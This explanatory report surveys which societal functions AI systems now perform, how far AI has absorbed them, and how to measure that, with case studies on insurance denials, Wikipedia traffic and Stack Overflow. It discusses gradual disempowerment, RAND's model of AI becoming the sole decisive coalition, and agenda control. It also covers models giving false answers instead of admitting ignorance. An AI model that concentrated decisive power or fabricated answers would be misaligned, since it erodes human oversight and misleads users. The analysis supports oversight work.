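# Which functions of society AI systems now perform, and where their failure would spread

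## What is a societal function, and what does it mean for AI to take one over?

A societal function is a job that someone or something must keep doing for a society to go on. Records have to stay findable, news has to reach the people it concerns, officials and firms have to decide cases, and money and electricity have to get to where people need them. For most of history, people did this work themselves, with help from paper, telephones and, later, ordinary computer programs. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that learns from data how to predict, sort, write or act, now does part of it. We have to identify these jobs before we can say how large that part is or what would happen if it went wrong.

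A refused health insurance claim in the United States involves several societal functions. After a patient has a scan, the clinic looks up the patient's record (memory). Its billing system turns the visit into standard codes and sends them to the insurer (information routing), which checks the codes against its policy and declines to pay (decision). The clinic and insurer then exchange documents until one of them concedes (coordination), and the outcome determines who pays for the scan (resource allocation). None of this works unless somebody keeps the software at both organizations running and keeps intruders out of it (upkeep).

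AI systems are now used at many of these points. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that both insurers and providers are rapidly adopting AI to process claims and prior authorization requests. HFMA's *Battle of the Bots intensifies over denials* (2026), an article for hospital finance staff, reported that initial refusals in 2025 sometimes came within seconds of submission. Hospitals say they need AI to fight back, and the journalists Roy and S K found that HCA Healthcare, the largest publicly traded US hospital chain, was using it to automate revenue management. Patients can use AI too. *AI vs. AI* (Vollers, 2025) described businesses and nonprofits whose AI products help people contest refusals. It is quite possible for a claim to pass through software used by the insurer, the hospital and the patient before anyone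 reads it closely.

### Miller's living systems

James Grier Miller made one of the most ambitious attempts to list what a society must keep doing. In *Living Systems*, Miller (1978) argued that life exists at seven levels: cell, organ, organism, group, organization, society and supranational system. At every level, the system takes in matter, energy and information, processes them and puts something out, and it needs the same 19 "critical subsystems". A subsystem is all the parts that together carry out one process, wherever they are. Two of the 19 handle both matter-energy and information, eight handle only matter and energy, and nine handle only information. According to Dean's *Living Systems Theory*, Jessie Miller added a timer in 1990, which brought the total to 20, ten of which handle only information.

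Miller's reason for expecting the same list everywhere was evolutionary. As cells gave rise to larger systems, each process split among more and more specialized units, but no process could drop out, because a system that lost one would not have endured. (Reproduction is the exception: an individual system can survive without it, though its kind cannot.)

The subsystems relevant to AI are those that process information. In *The Earth as a System*, Miller and Miller define memory as the subsystem that stores information for different periods, and the channel and net as the routes that carry information to all parts of the system. The associator carries out the first stage of learning by forming lasting links between items of information. The decider receives information from every other subsystem and sends out the information that controls the whole system. Other subsystems bring in information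 from outside, translate between the system's private code and the codes outsiders use, or report changes within the system, as accounting does.

A system does not need its own parts for every process. Human infants depend on adults to feed them, and a person with a failing heart may depend on a pacemaker. Miller calls an artifact, meaning anything an animal or a person has made, a prosthesis when it carries out a process that the system cannot do without. The idea also applies to societies and their computers. In *Applications of Living Systems Theory*, Miller and Miller (1992) asked whether expert systems, the AI programs of that period, might some day carry out some functions of stock markets "and even of higher level systems".

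The decider is a special case. Another system may take over parts of it, but Miller and Miller argue that a living system that loses all its decider components is no longer a separate system. In their example, a victor dissolves the government of a conquered society, which then becomes a component of the society that rules it. On this view, handing over all decisions differs in kind from handing over some of them. The same concern appears in the argument known as gradual disempowerment.

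Supporters of Miller's theory have tested it. In one set of experiments, researchers fed information faster and faster into single nerve fibres from frogs, the optic tracts of rats, individual people, groups of three and laboratory "organizations" of nine. In each case output rose, levelled off and then fell towards zero. The pattern held at all five levels, but none of them was a society. In a 1985 letter, printed as Powers (2011) in *What's wrong with 'Behavioral Science'?*, the control theorist William Powers made the more basic criticism that Miller described what happens in living things without explaining how it works.

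Swanson's *Living Systems Theory and Entity-Systems Theory* makes the criticism of Miller that matters most for AI. Miller describes a subsystem in detail when a system carries out the process itself, but once the system passes it to another system or to a prosthesis, the process "simply goes into a black box". Miller's list is therefore useful for naming functions but of little help in judging a handover to AI, where we most need to know who supplies the AI, whether anything could replace it, and whether anyone can see how it works.

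### The 55 National Critical Functions

Governments have approached the same problem by considering the damage a function's failure would cause. *National Critical Functions*, a list from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers 55 functions whose disruption, corruption or dysfunction would have "a debilitating effect" on the country's security, economy, or public health or safety.

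The list grew out of the US government's failed attempt to protect critical infrastructure by cataloguing assets after the attacks of September 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and that it included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear plants and dams. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations separately. The database gave officials little idea of what depended on these assets. Policy then moved towards keeping functions going, so that the loss of any single asset would matter less, though later directives brought back some of the asset lists.

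CISA sorts the 55 functions into four groups. The GAO, Congress's auditor, counts nine under "connect" (internet routing, for example), nine under "distribute" (electricity, cargo), 24 under "manage" (elections, medical care, payments) and 13 under "supply" (water, food, housing). Officials told the GAO that the framework should help them assess how failures spread across sectors. It is still in use, though some users find it too long. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a 100-day project on AI-related threats to small infrastructure operators, narrowed the list to the functions most immediately needed to keep people alive. It also set out to map the dependencies among the 55.

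Each list misses part of what the refused claim involves. On CISA's list, the claim falls under insurance services, medical care, access to medical records and payment settlement, which are recognizable institutions with owners and regulators. Miller's decider subsystem covers the job of deciding cases about people but doesn't identify the institutions that do it. Banking, law enforcement and housing also involve that job, and CISA has no entry for it. If firms in all these fields bought the same model to decide cases, CISA's list would show separate functions with nothing to connect them.

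### Is a society the kind of thing that has functions?

An old objection to all such lists is that a society is not an organism, and the word "function" implies a purpose. Hearts pump because natural selection favoured animals whose hearts pumped, but no comparable process designed the insurance industry, and calling the refusal of claims one of its functions can sound like saying that it ought to refuse them. Miller is open to this objection because his criteria for a living system, as ISSS's *Living System (Miller)* gives them, include being a unitary system "with purposes and goals".

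Miller and Miller saw part of the difficulty. They granted that nothing physically joins the members of a society, that people move from one society to another, and that cities consist largely of buildings, buses and power lines. They answered that societies carry out the same basic processes anyway, and that bodies are less tightly joined than they look, since white blood cells move around much like free-living amoebas. This shows a likeness but not a purpose, and people close to the theory have made weaker claims for it. Swanson holds that social and biological entities are "distinctly different", though they need similar subsystems. In *The Living Systems Theory of James Grier Miller*, Elaine Parent, a close associate of Miller's, called the theory's concepts "metaphorical only".

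The blog noetist treats the Earth as a superorganism and AI as a "new organ" in it, and compares a decider captured by misaligned AI to a tumour. Metaphors of this sort can mislead because they assume harm. A tumour is a disease by definition, but we have to investigate whether an AI system does harm in a bank or a court.

An inventory doesn't need the organism analogy, however. It only needs to identify what else stops when a job is no longer done. If payments no longer clear, shops cannot sell and employers cannot pay wages, whatever anyone thinks payments are for. CISA's definition already works this way, since it is based on the consequences of disruption. Similarly, *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes some AI systems as actors in society and calls this a "functional, not ontological, claim", meaning that it is about what the systems do and not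 about whether they are persons or have minds.

We think part of the objection still holds, because "going on" is not a neutral standard. CISA's list includes "Conduct Elections" and "Preserve Constitutional Rights", and a country could lose both and still feed itself. Whoever draws up the list is deciding what kind of society should continue, though this is now an open choice that others can dispute rather than a claim about nature.

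### Six functions

Both lists are too broad for a study of AI. Growing food, moving freight and treating sewage are vital, but they are mainly physical work, and AI is involved mostly through the information used to direct them. The six functions below consist largely of handling information or using it to direct money and power. Other functions depend on all six, and AI already does a visible part of each of the six.

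| Function | The job | Nearest in Miller | Nearest among the 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keep knowledge and records so that people can find them again | Memory | Maintain access to medical records |
| Information routing | Settle which information reaches whom | Channel and net | Provide internet-based content, information and communication services |
| Decision | Settle cases about people and organizations | Decider | Enforce law; provide insurance services |
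| Coordination | Fit together the actions of separate people, firms and machines | Decider | Maintain supply chains |
| Resource allocation | Direct money and electricity to their uses | Distributor | Provide payment services; distribute electricity |
| Upkeep | Write, repair and defend software | Producer (repair); boundary (protection) | Provide information technology; manage cyber incidents |

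Some of these functions match Miller's only loosely. He assigned coordination to the decider, but a delivery network or a market can coordinate thousands of firms without anyone deciding for the whole, so coordination has its own row here. He treated money as a special kind of information flow, which helps explain why software can move it so easily. Upkeep is narrower than his repair of damage. It covers only software, because the other five functions now run on it.

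The most debatable omission is the associator, the function of learning new things, because AI does a good deal of scientific research. This list leaves it out because a society can live for some time on what it already knows, but could not last nearly so long without payments or working records. Someone more interested in long-run progress than in continuity would draw up a different list.

### Four kinds of system called AI

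The AI systems that perform these functions operate in very different ways. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual pattern as a chain from data to prediction to action. A model estimates a quantity such as demand or risk, and then a rule, a person or another program acts on the estimate. The paper finds that AI is taking on more of this chain, moving from making estimates to ranking options, allocating resources and carrying out plans.

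Predictive scoring comes in the middle of the chain. The system takes a record, such as a loan application, compares it with patterns in past cases and returns a number, such as the chance that the borrower will default. To turn that number into a decision, somebody has to set the threshold below which an applicant gets the loan, which is a policy choice.

A ranking algorithm, such as the one behind a search engine or social media feed, scores many items for one person and sorts them. Even if it removes nothing, it affects what people see, because few of them scroll far down the list.

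A foundation model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a large model that a company trains on broad data and that it or others build into many products. The same model may summarize medical notes in one product and draft insurance appeals in another, so a single flaw can appear in products that seem unrelated.

An agent carries out a task in many steps without needing instructions for each one. Typically, a foundation model chooses a step, uses a software tool such as a web browser or a payment system, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it marks the task as finished. People can check an AI system's score before acting on it, but an agent may already have acted on a mistake, for example by sending money, before anyone can check.

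Whatever kind of system performs a function, four properties bear on what happens when it fails:

- Concentration is the degree to which the function depends on a few providers, the companies that supply models or the cloud computing they run on.
- Redundancy is the presence of another way to perform the function when the first one fails.
- Overseeability is how far people can see what a system does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time.
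- A cascade is a failure in one system that causes failures in the systems depending on it.

### Four degrees of absorption

These properties matter more the further AI has taken over a function, and AI's role has four levels. At the first level, AI assists, as when a patient uses a chatbot to write an appeal they could have written without it. At the second, AI mediates, meaning people reach the function only through the AI system. Someone who gets all their news from a social media feed is in this position, even though no AI system has made a decision about them. At the third, AI decides subject to review, as when a lender's scoring system rejects an application and a loan officer can reverse the result. At the fourth, AI decides alone, as when a trading program buys shares before anyone could look at the order. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count loan approvals and financial trades among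 the things AI systems now do with little human involvement.

The degree describes a particular use of a technology, so one foundation model can be at different steps in different offices. The steps also don't measure importance. A feed that mediates the news for millions of people may matter far more than a program that decides on its own when to reorder printer paper.

It can also be hard to say which step a system is on. UnitedHealth told the trade publication Healthcare Brew (2025) that it does not use AI for "adverse coverage decisions", and Cigna said that AI does not deny claims there. Providers say that health plans do use AI for denials. Both sides could be sincere if, for example, software marks a claim as failing the policy and an employee signs the refusal. The insurer could then say that the employee made the decision, while the provider could say that the software did.

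Measures of delegation, such as how often the employee overrules the software and how long each review takes, would be better evidence than refusal rates. The magazine POZ, which carried Vollers's article, reports that 41% of providers said in 2025 that insurers refused more than a tenth of their claims, up from 30% three years earlier. Insurers brought in more AI over the same years, but a stricter policy applied by hand could have produced the same rise.

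## How can we tell how much of a function AI has taken over?

There is no standard measure of how much of a societal function AI performs. Statisticians count the firms and workers that use AI, developers study what people do with their AI products, and researchers estimate which tasks an AI system could do. We learn much more from these methods about AI that assists people than about AI that makes decisions.

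### Counting firms and workers

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. By late 2025, about 10% of them said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about use in any business function in November 2025. The change in wording caused the jump, so the two series cannot be joined. Under the new wording, the share has kept rising, reaching 24.6% by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

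The share of firms that use AI counts a bakery and a bank equally. Using the Census survey, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI over the winter of 2025–26, but the figure was 32% when they weighted firms by number of employees. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, put the October rate at 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees. Even a weighted rate can obscure a large change in one function. For example, the national figure would hardly move if the few companies that process most card payments all adopted AI.

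Surveys of workers show more AI use than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of US workers said they used generative AI for work in late 2025. Large firms employ more people, which explains part of the gap, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds workers using AI at firms that have not formally adopted it. Payment records give a still higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product as of September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). These records include subscriptions that nobody opens and leave out free accounts.

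European figures vary in the same way. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) puts the figure at 30% of workers. In another EU survey a year later, 42% of small and medium-sized companies said they used AI or "algorithmic management", a category that also includes scheduling and monitoring software with no AI in it. Colajanni's *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (2026) found that smaller firms lagged behind larger ones in AI use in every country studied.

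A few survey questions address how far AI has gone inside a firm. Bonney and colleagues report that 57% of the US firms using AI have it in three or fewer business functions, and that 66% use it only to support tasks people already do. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 61% of companies in the EU survey of smaller firms said AI helped them take decisions, and that companies described only 2% of decisions as fully automated. These are managers' own descriptions, and they may leave out decisions that AI makes and an employee merely signs, as in the dispute over insurance refusals. Non-response adds to the uncertainty, since only about 10% of the businesses in the US sample answered, or some 117,000 firms.

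Governments also list their own AI systems. US federal agencies, for example, have published yearly inventories. These are useful for finding out which systems exist, but a transcription tool used in one office and a model that scores every benefit application each get one entry. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how much of an agency's decision-making AI now does.

### What an AI company can see

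Anthropic regularly studies how people use its AI model, Claude. The March edition of its Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) sorts conversations into five patterns. In the two that count as automation, the user gives an order and takes the result ("directive") or sends the result back with corrections until it is good enough ("feedback loop"). In the three that count as augmentation, the user works on a task with Claude, asks it to check something, or asks it to explain something. Between November 2025 and February 2026, augmentation rose slightly on the Claude website, and automation fell sharply in traffic from businesses and developers who build Claude into their own software. Anthropic still describes that traffic as far more likely to be directive.

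By June, long tasks carried out by agents had become so common that chat transcripts no longer gave a full picture. In its newest edition, Anthropic (2026) therefore also scored how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, while the median session that did so in Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programmers, took a single human prompt. Across all outputs, about two thirds of the difference in autonomy between the two products arose because people delegated more of the work within the same kind of task, so knowing the task alone is not enough to tell how much of it people hand over.

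These figures describe one company's customers. People in computing jobs make up about 30% of those who answered Anthropic's linked survey, compared with 4% of US employment. The split between automation and augmentation also reflects the form of a conversation, not its consequences. A request to alphabetize a list counts as automation. If a loan officer discusses an application with Claude for ten rounds and then follows its advice, the conversation would probably count as augmentation, although Claude's advice may have decided the case.

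### What agents could do, and what people have handed over

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, estimate what people could delegate. They had two language models rate 18,796 descriptions of tasks from a US database of occupations, assuming the AI agents that were publicly available in October 2026. The result is the Agent Delegability Index, which uses four levels:

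- No meaningful role: the agent can neither do nor greatly speed up any substantial part of the task.
- Augmentation: a person does the task with step-by-step help.
- Partial delegation: given a goal, an agent can carry out substantial steps from start to finish, but a person must still do at least one essential step, or review and correct the work before use.
- Full delegation: an agent can finish the whole task to the standard of a competent worker, and the person only assigns it and accepts the result.

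Where the two models disagreed, the researchers took the lower level. They weighted each task by its importance and frequency within an occupation, and each occupation by the number of people who do it in 146 countries. An occupation's score is the combined weight of its partly and fully delegable tasks. If partly delegable tasks made up half of a clerk's job and fully delegable ones a fifth, the job would score 70%.

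For world employment the score is 35.2%, of which only 2.5% is fully delegable. The score is higher than the share of work that agents could do, because a task counts in full as soon as an agent can do substantial parts of it. The researchers separately estimate that agents could take over 29.5% of working time.

The raters also recorded four barriers that can keep a task from being fully delegated. Physical barriers apply to tasks that need a body. Accountability barriers apply where law, licensing or liability requires a person to do the work or sign it. Trust barriers apply to tasks that depend on personal trust, care or persuasion, and access barriers apply to tasks that depend on systems or places an agent cannot normally reach. Access is the most common barrier in office work, affecting 74% of managers' tasks by weight. An employer can remove it by giving the agent a login. Accountability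 affects 45% of professionals' tasks but only 11% of clerks', which helps explain why clerical work has by far the largest fully delegable share.

The headline figure depends heavily on the rater. It is 35.3% using one model's ratings and 51.4% using the other's. Telling the first model that it was a coding agent raised the share of test tasks it judged at least partly delegable from 37.6% to 56.8%. People who rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers were also more generous than the models' combined rating. They judged 50 tasks fully delegable, but the combined rating classed 42 of those as partly delegable. According to Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, the disagreement was almost entirely about whether somebody still needs to check the result. The 2.5% figure therefore partly reflects a judgement about how much checking a competent employer should want.

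People have not delegated all the work they could to AI agents. An agent may cost more than a local worker, the employer may not have connected the systems the agent needs, or nobody may be willing to answer for its mistakes. Across occupations, the index of what agents can do correlates more closely with an older estimate of which jobs language models could speed up (0.93) than with observed use of Claude (0.69). The index is presented as an upper bound on delegation, but that holds only for work that agents do competently. People can also delegate work that agents do badly, which the index does not measure.

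### Five percent of a ruling

Even a perfect record of who did which task would not show who controlled the outcome. Suppose a judge must decide whether a landlord may evict a tenant. The judge asks an AI system whether the tenant's receipts are genuine, and it answers that they are forged. The judge allows the eviction because of that finding, even though it makes up only 5% of the ruling and the judge wrote the rest alone.

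In another court, the judge examines the receipts, finds for the tenant, and only then has an AI system write up the history of the case, the relevant law and the standard closing paragraphs. The AI drafts 95% of this ruling but has no effect on who wins, provided the judge checks the draft. If it had also summarized the evidence before the judge decided, it could have greatly influenced the outcome while drafting the same share of the ruling. To measure the AI's control, we would have to change what it contributed and see whether the outcome changed.

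### Counting who can settle a decision

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organization RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model control over outcomes using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

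For example, a committee of five people might grant licences by majority vote, and then give some of its five votes to a single AI model.

| Who holds the five votes | Minimal decisive coalitions | Fewest people needed for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Five people | Any three people (10 coalitions) | 3 |
| Three people, and a model with two votes | The model and any one person, or all three people (4 coalitions) | 1 |
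| Two people, and a model with three votes | The model alone (1 coalition) | 0 |

If the model has two of the five votes, people still hold the majority, but the model's choice wins if any one of them agrees with it. If it has three, the other two people still attend and vote, but they cannot change any result. Moon and Boudreaux identify this as the end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

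They call the change in this example AI enfranchisement, because AI gains decision-making power. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. Cutting the committee to three people, for example, would lower the number needed for a decision from three to two. The remaining route is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that reach people. Suppose software picks three of 40 applicants and five people vote on those three. Counting the voters gives the same result as the first row of the table, even though the software has already ruled out 37 applicants. Whoever does the counting will see the software's power only if they treat the shortlist as part of the decision.

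The model shows that such shifts can be measured in principle and have a mathematical end point, but it does not estimate how close any real court, bank or ministry is to that point. Each handover may be sensible by itself, so only a count of the people in decisive coalitions, kept over time, would show the total. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend considering minimum numbers of people for high-stakes decisions and testing whether an organization could go back to human decision-making. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says that people might have lost the necessary skills by the time it tried. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making.

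However, a person who approves everything still counts as a member of a coalition. The blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending reviewers cases they should flag and checking whether they do. One reply points out that a reviewer may notice an error and still not act, for instance because they are worried about liability.

The post also explains why adoption is a poor sign of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over people's roles in the economy, culture and government. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may have gained power by doing so. This is a problem for dashboards such as *Tracking AI Influence*, a website that aims to collect indicators of AI's influence over important societal functions. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes periodic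 tests of how well people work without AI. If a claims examiner judged 90 of 100 test cases correctly in January and 84 in July, the examiner's score without AI would have fallen by an average of one case a month, even if the examiner and the AI together had improved. Di Santi and Florida have so far tried their measures only in a simulation.

### What nobody records

No public source shows which decisions inside firms now depend on AI output. Surveys record whether a firm uses AI and in which departments, and an AI company sees only the traffic to its own models. When a firm runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, the company that made the model does not see that use.

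*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) offers one of the few inside views of a company's AI use. It reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is an extreme case, and an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs around AI. Interviews can explain how a firm changes, but not how common the change is, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the findings.

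Unofficial use by public officials is even harder to detect. An official can paste a case file into a personal chatbot account and copy the answer into a decision. This use would not appear in the agency's inventory, which lists the systems the agency has adopted. The chatbot's provider might record it as a document summary with no link to a public office, and the decision would carry only the official's name. Employees of private firms use AI that their employers have not adopted, so some officials probably do too, and published counts of AI in government are likely too low.

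## How much of what society remembers is now stored in or reached through AI?

Nobody has measured what share of society's knowledge people now reach through AI. Wikipedia's reach gives a rough sense of the scale. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27 that 5 billion people consume Wikipedia content in some form, while 1.5 billion read it on Wikipedia's own sites each month. The foundation calculated the larger figure as 90% of internet users, assuming that people who use search engines come across Wikipedia content there. That figure includes ordinary search results as well as AI answers, so it is at best an upper limit on how many people get Wikipedia content through AI.

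### Three places where AI keeps knowledge

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine what it writes, and a large model has billions of them. In training, software has the model predict the next word in a passage, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. After training on enough texts about Australia, the model will answer "Canberra" when someone asks for the country's capital. That association is spread across many weights that also help produce other answers, so nobody can look it up as a separate entry.

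A single fact stored in a model's weights is hard to correct. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found that such edits often don't update other facts that depend on the changed one. Deletion is also hard to confirm, because a model that doesn't give a fact when asked one way may give it when the question is reworded.

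Retrieval leaves the knowledge in documents and fetches it when someone asks a question. Typically, the operator splits the documents into short passages and has a model turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The system turns the question into a list too, picks the passages whose lists are closest, and gives them with the question to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Many chatbots use an ordinary search engine to find the passages. If the owner of a document corrects it, the answer can change as soon as the system fetches the new version, although the model may still misread a correct passage.

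The third kind of memory consists of stored records. Some chatbots save past conversations, or short notes that the model writes about the user, and give the relevant ones to the model in later chats. Office assistants do much the same with a firm's emails, contracts and meeting notes. Deleting a note may not delete the conversation it came from, and the provider may keep a copy of both. In May 2025, for example, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and the company had to keep saving them until September.

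| Where the knowledge is | Who can inspect an entry | Who can correct it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nobody directly; people can only question the model and test it | The developer, or anyone with the skill if the weights are public | The same people can try, but can't easily prove that they succeeded |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone with access to the source | The document's owner | The owner, or the operator of the index, though copies may survive elsewhere |
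| Stored conversations and files | The user, the employer or the provider, depending on the product | Usually the user or the employer | Usually the user or the employer, within the provider's and the courts' rules on keeping data |

### What models do when they don't know

A language model can produce a plausible answer even when it hasn't learned the fact, whereas a search of a library catalogue returns nothing if the library doesn't have the book. It therefore matters how often the model answers "I don't know" instead.

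Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

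These rates cover only the questions that a model could not answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gives false answers to 59% of the other ten, or about six. A second model answers only 40 correctly and gives false answers to 11% of the other 60, or about seven. The first model gives slightly fewer false answers despite its much higher rate. The rate is most informative about obscure subjects, where models can answer the fewest questions and few readers would notice a mistake.

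### Wikipedia has fewer human readers

According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, human page views on Wikipedia were 8% lower from March to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The fall became visible after Wikimedia found that a spike in visits from Brazil came from bots and reclassified such traffic. According to Pew Research Center, bots and other nonhuman visitors viewed pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, nearly half the yearly average for humans over the past decade.

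The longer trend is steeper and harder to explain. Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, found that views of a sample of 5,000 articles on core subjects, across eight languages, fell by 26% between 2016–19 and the year to March 2026. Articles on mathematics, the physical sciences and technology lost between 43% and 85% of their views, while biographies and geography lost less than 10% in half the languages. This is roughly what we would expect if people now asked chatbots for explanations. But English Wikipedia lost the least of the eight, although English speakers use chatbots heavily. Villa thinks AI is probably the biggest cause but also mentions social media, apps and changes in Google's search results. An essay in The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, instead attributes most of the decline to a change between generations.

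*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolated the effect of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Google began showing them to all US users in May 2024 but did not show them by default in Germany or France during the months studied. The study could therefore compare about half a million English articles with their German versions, and a similar set with their French versions.

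In the comparison with German, average monthly visits from search engines to an English article fell 15.7%, from 4,222 before May 2024 to 3,559 afterwards. Visits to the German versions fell 10.8%, from 624 to 557. English traffic was therefore 5.45% lower than it would have been if it had followed the German trend. The comparison with French gives 4.82%. On average, that amounts to about 100 million fewer visits a month.

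Most of the English decline therefore also happened in German, where AI Overviews were not on by default. Some of that shared decline may be due to chatbots, which people in all three countries could use. The estimate understates the effect on people who saw a summary, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States and Google did not show summaries for every search. The estimate ends in December 2024, before AI Overviews reached the European Union. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that Google disputes using search referrals as the measure.

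Wikipedia could eventually get worse if fewer people read it. Wikimedia counts about 273,000 editors, or one for every 5,500 readers, and says in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* that fewer visits may bring fewer volunteers and donors. If an 8% loss of readers led to an 8% loss of editors, Wikipedia would lose about 22,000 editors. The real loss could be much smaller, because someone who only wants a date and gets it from an AI summary was probably never going to edit. Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) found in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* that new, popular articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more views and edits than dissimilar ones, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe the evidence on editing as weaker.

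### Stack Overflow has almost stopped growing

Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions, has declined far more. It received 207,204 questions in March 2014 and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), which used the site's public database.

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (peak) | 2,183,926 |
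| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 |

The decline began long before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. By then, questions had fallen by 39% since 2016, and many newcomers complained of hostile moderators. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that the moderators' strike of 2023 and changes to the site's rules on AI content also affected the figures. If the trend of 2016–22 had continued, the site would have lost about 22% of its questions over the next three years, but it lost 92%. AI is the most likely reason for most of the difference, though this comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the strike.

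Smaller estimates from the early period need more care. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice with 90 hobby communities, using the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's release. It found no decline in requests for advice and could rule out one larger than 3.4%. The same analysis for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had an effect, found differences as large as the ones other studies had attributed to AI. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but these communities had already been shrinking at about that rate every year.

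Stack Overflow questions about the programming language Python have become harder since ChatGPT's release. For *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model grade the questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions disappeared mainly from topics the site already covered well, where models had the most text to learn from. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* also reports that questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9% around ChatGPT's debut.

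If the whole site followed the pattern for Python, the number of advanced questions also fell, by about 70%. Their share of all questions rose to between three and four times its earlier level, but the total number of questions fell by more than 90%.

A smaller sister site for programmers who use the Ethereum blockchain also complicates the story. Its questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, but *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) found no shift towards the kinds of task that tend to get poor answers. Its experts had begun to leave before this decline. Users with the highest reputation scores wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9% in 2022.

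Stack Overflow's archive of about 24 million questions remains online. But when a programmer solves a new problem with a chatbot, the exchange is usually stored in a private account and on the provider's computers, where the next person with the same problem cannot find it.

### Models that learn from models

Developers trained AI models on Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and much of the rest of the public web. As people post more AI-written text, later models may learn partly from the output of earlier ones.

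Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme version of this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this degradation "model collapse".

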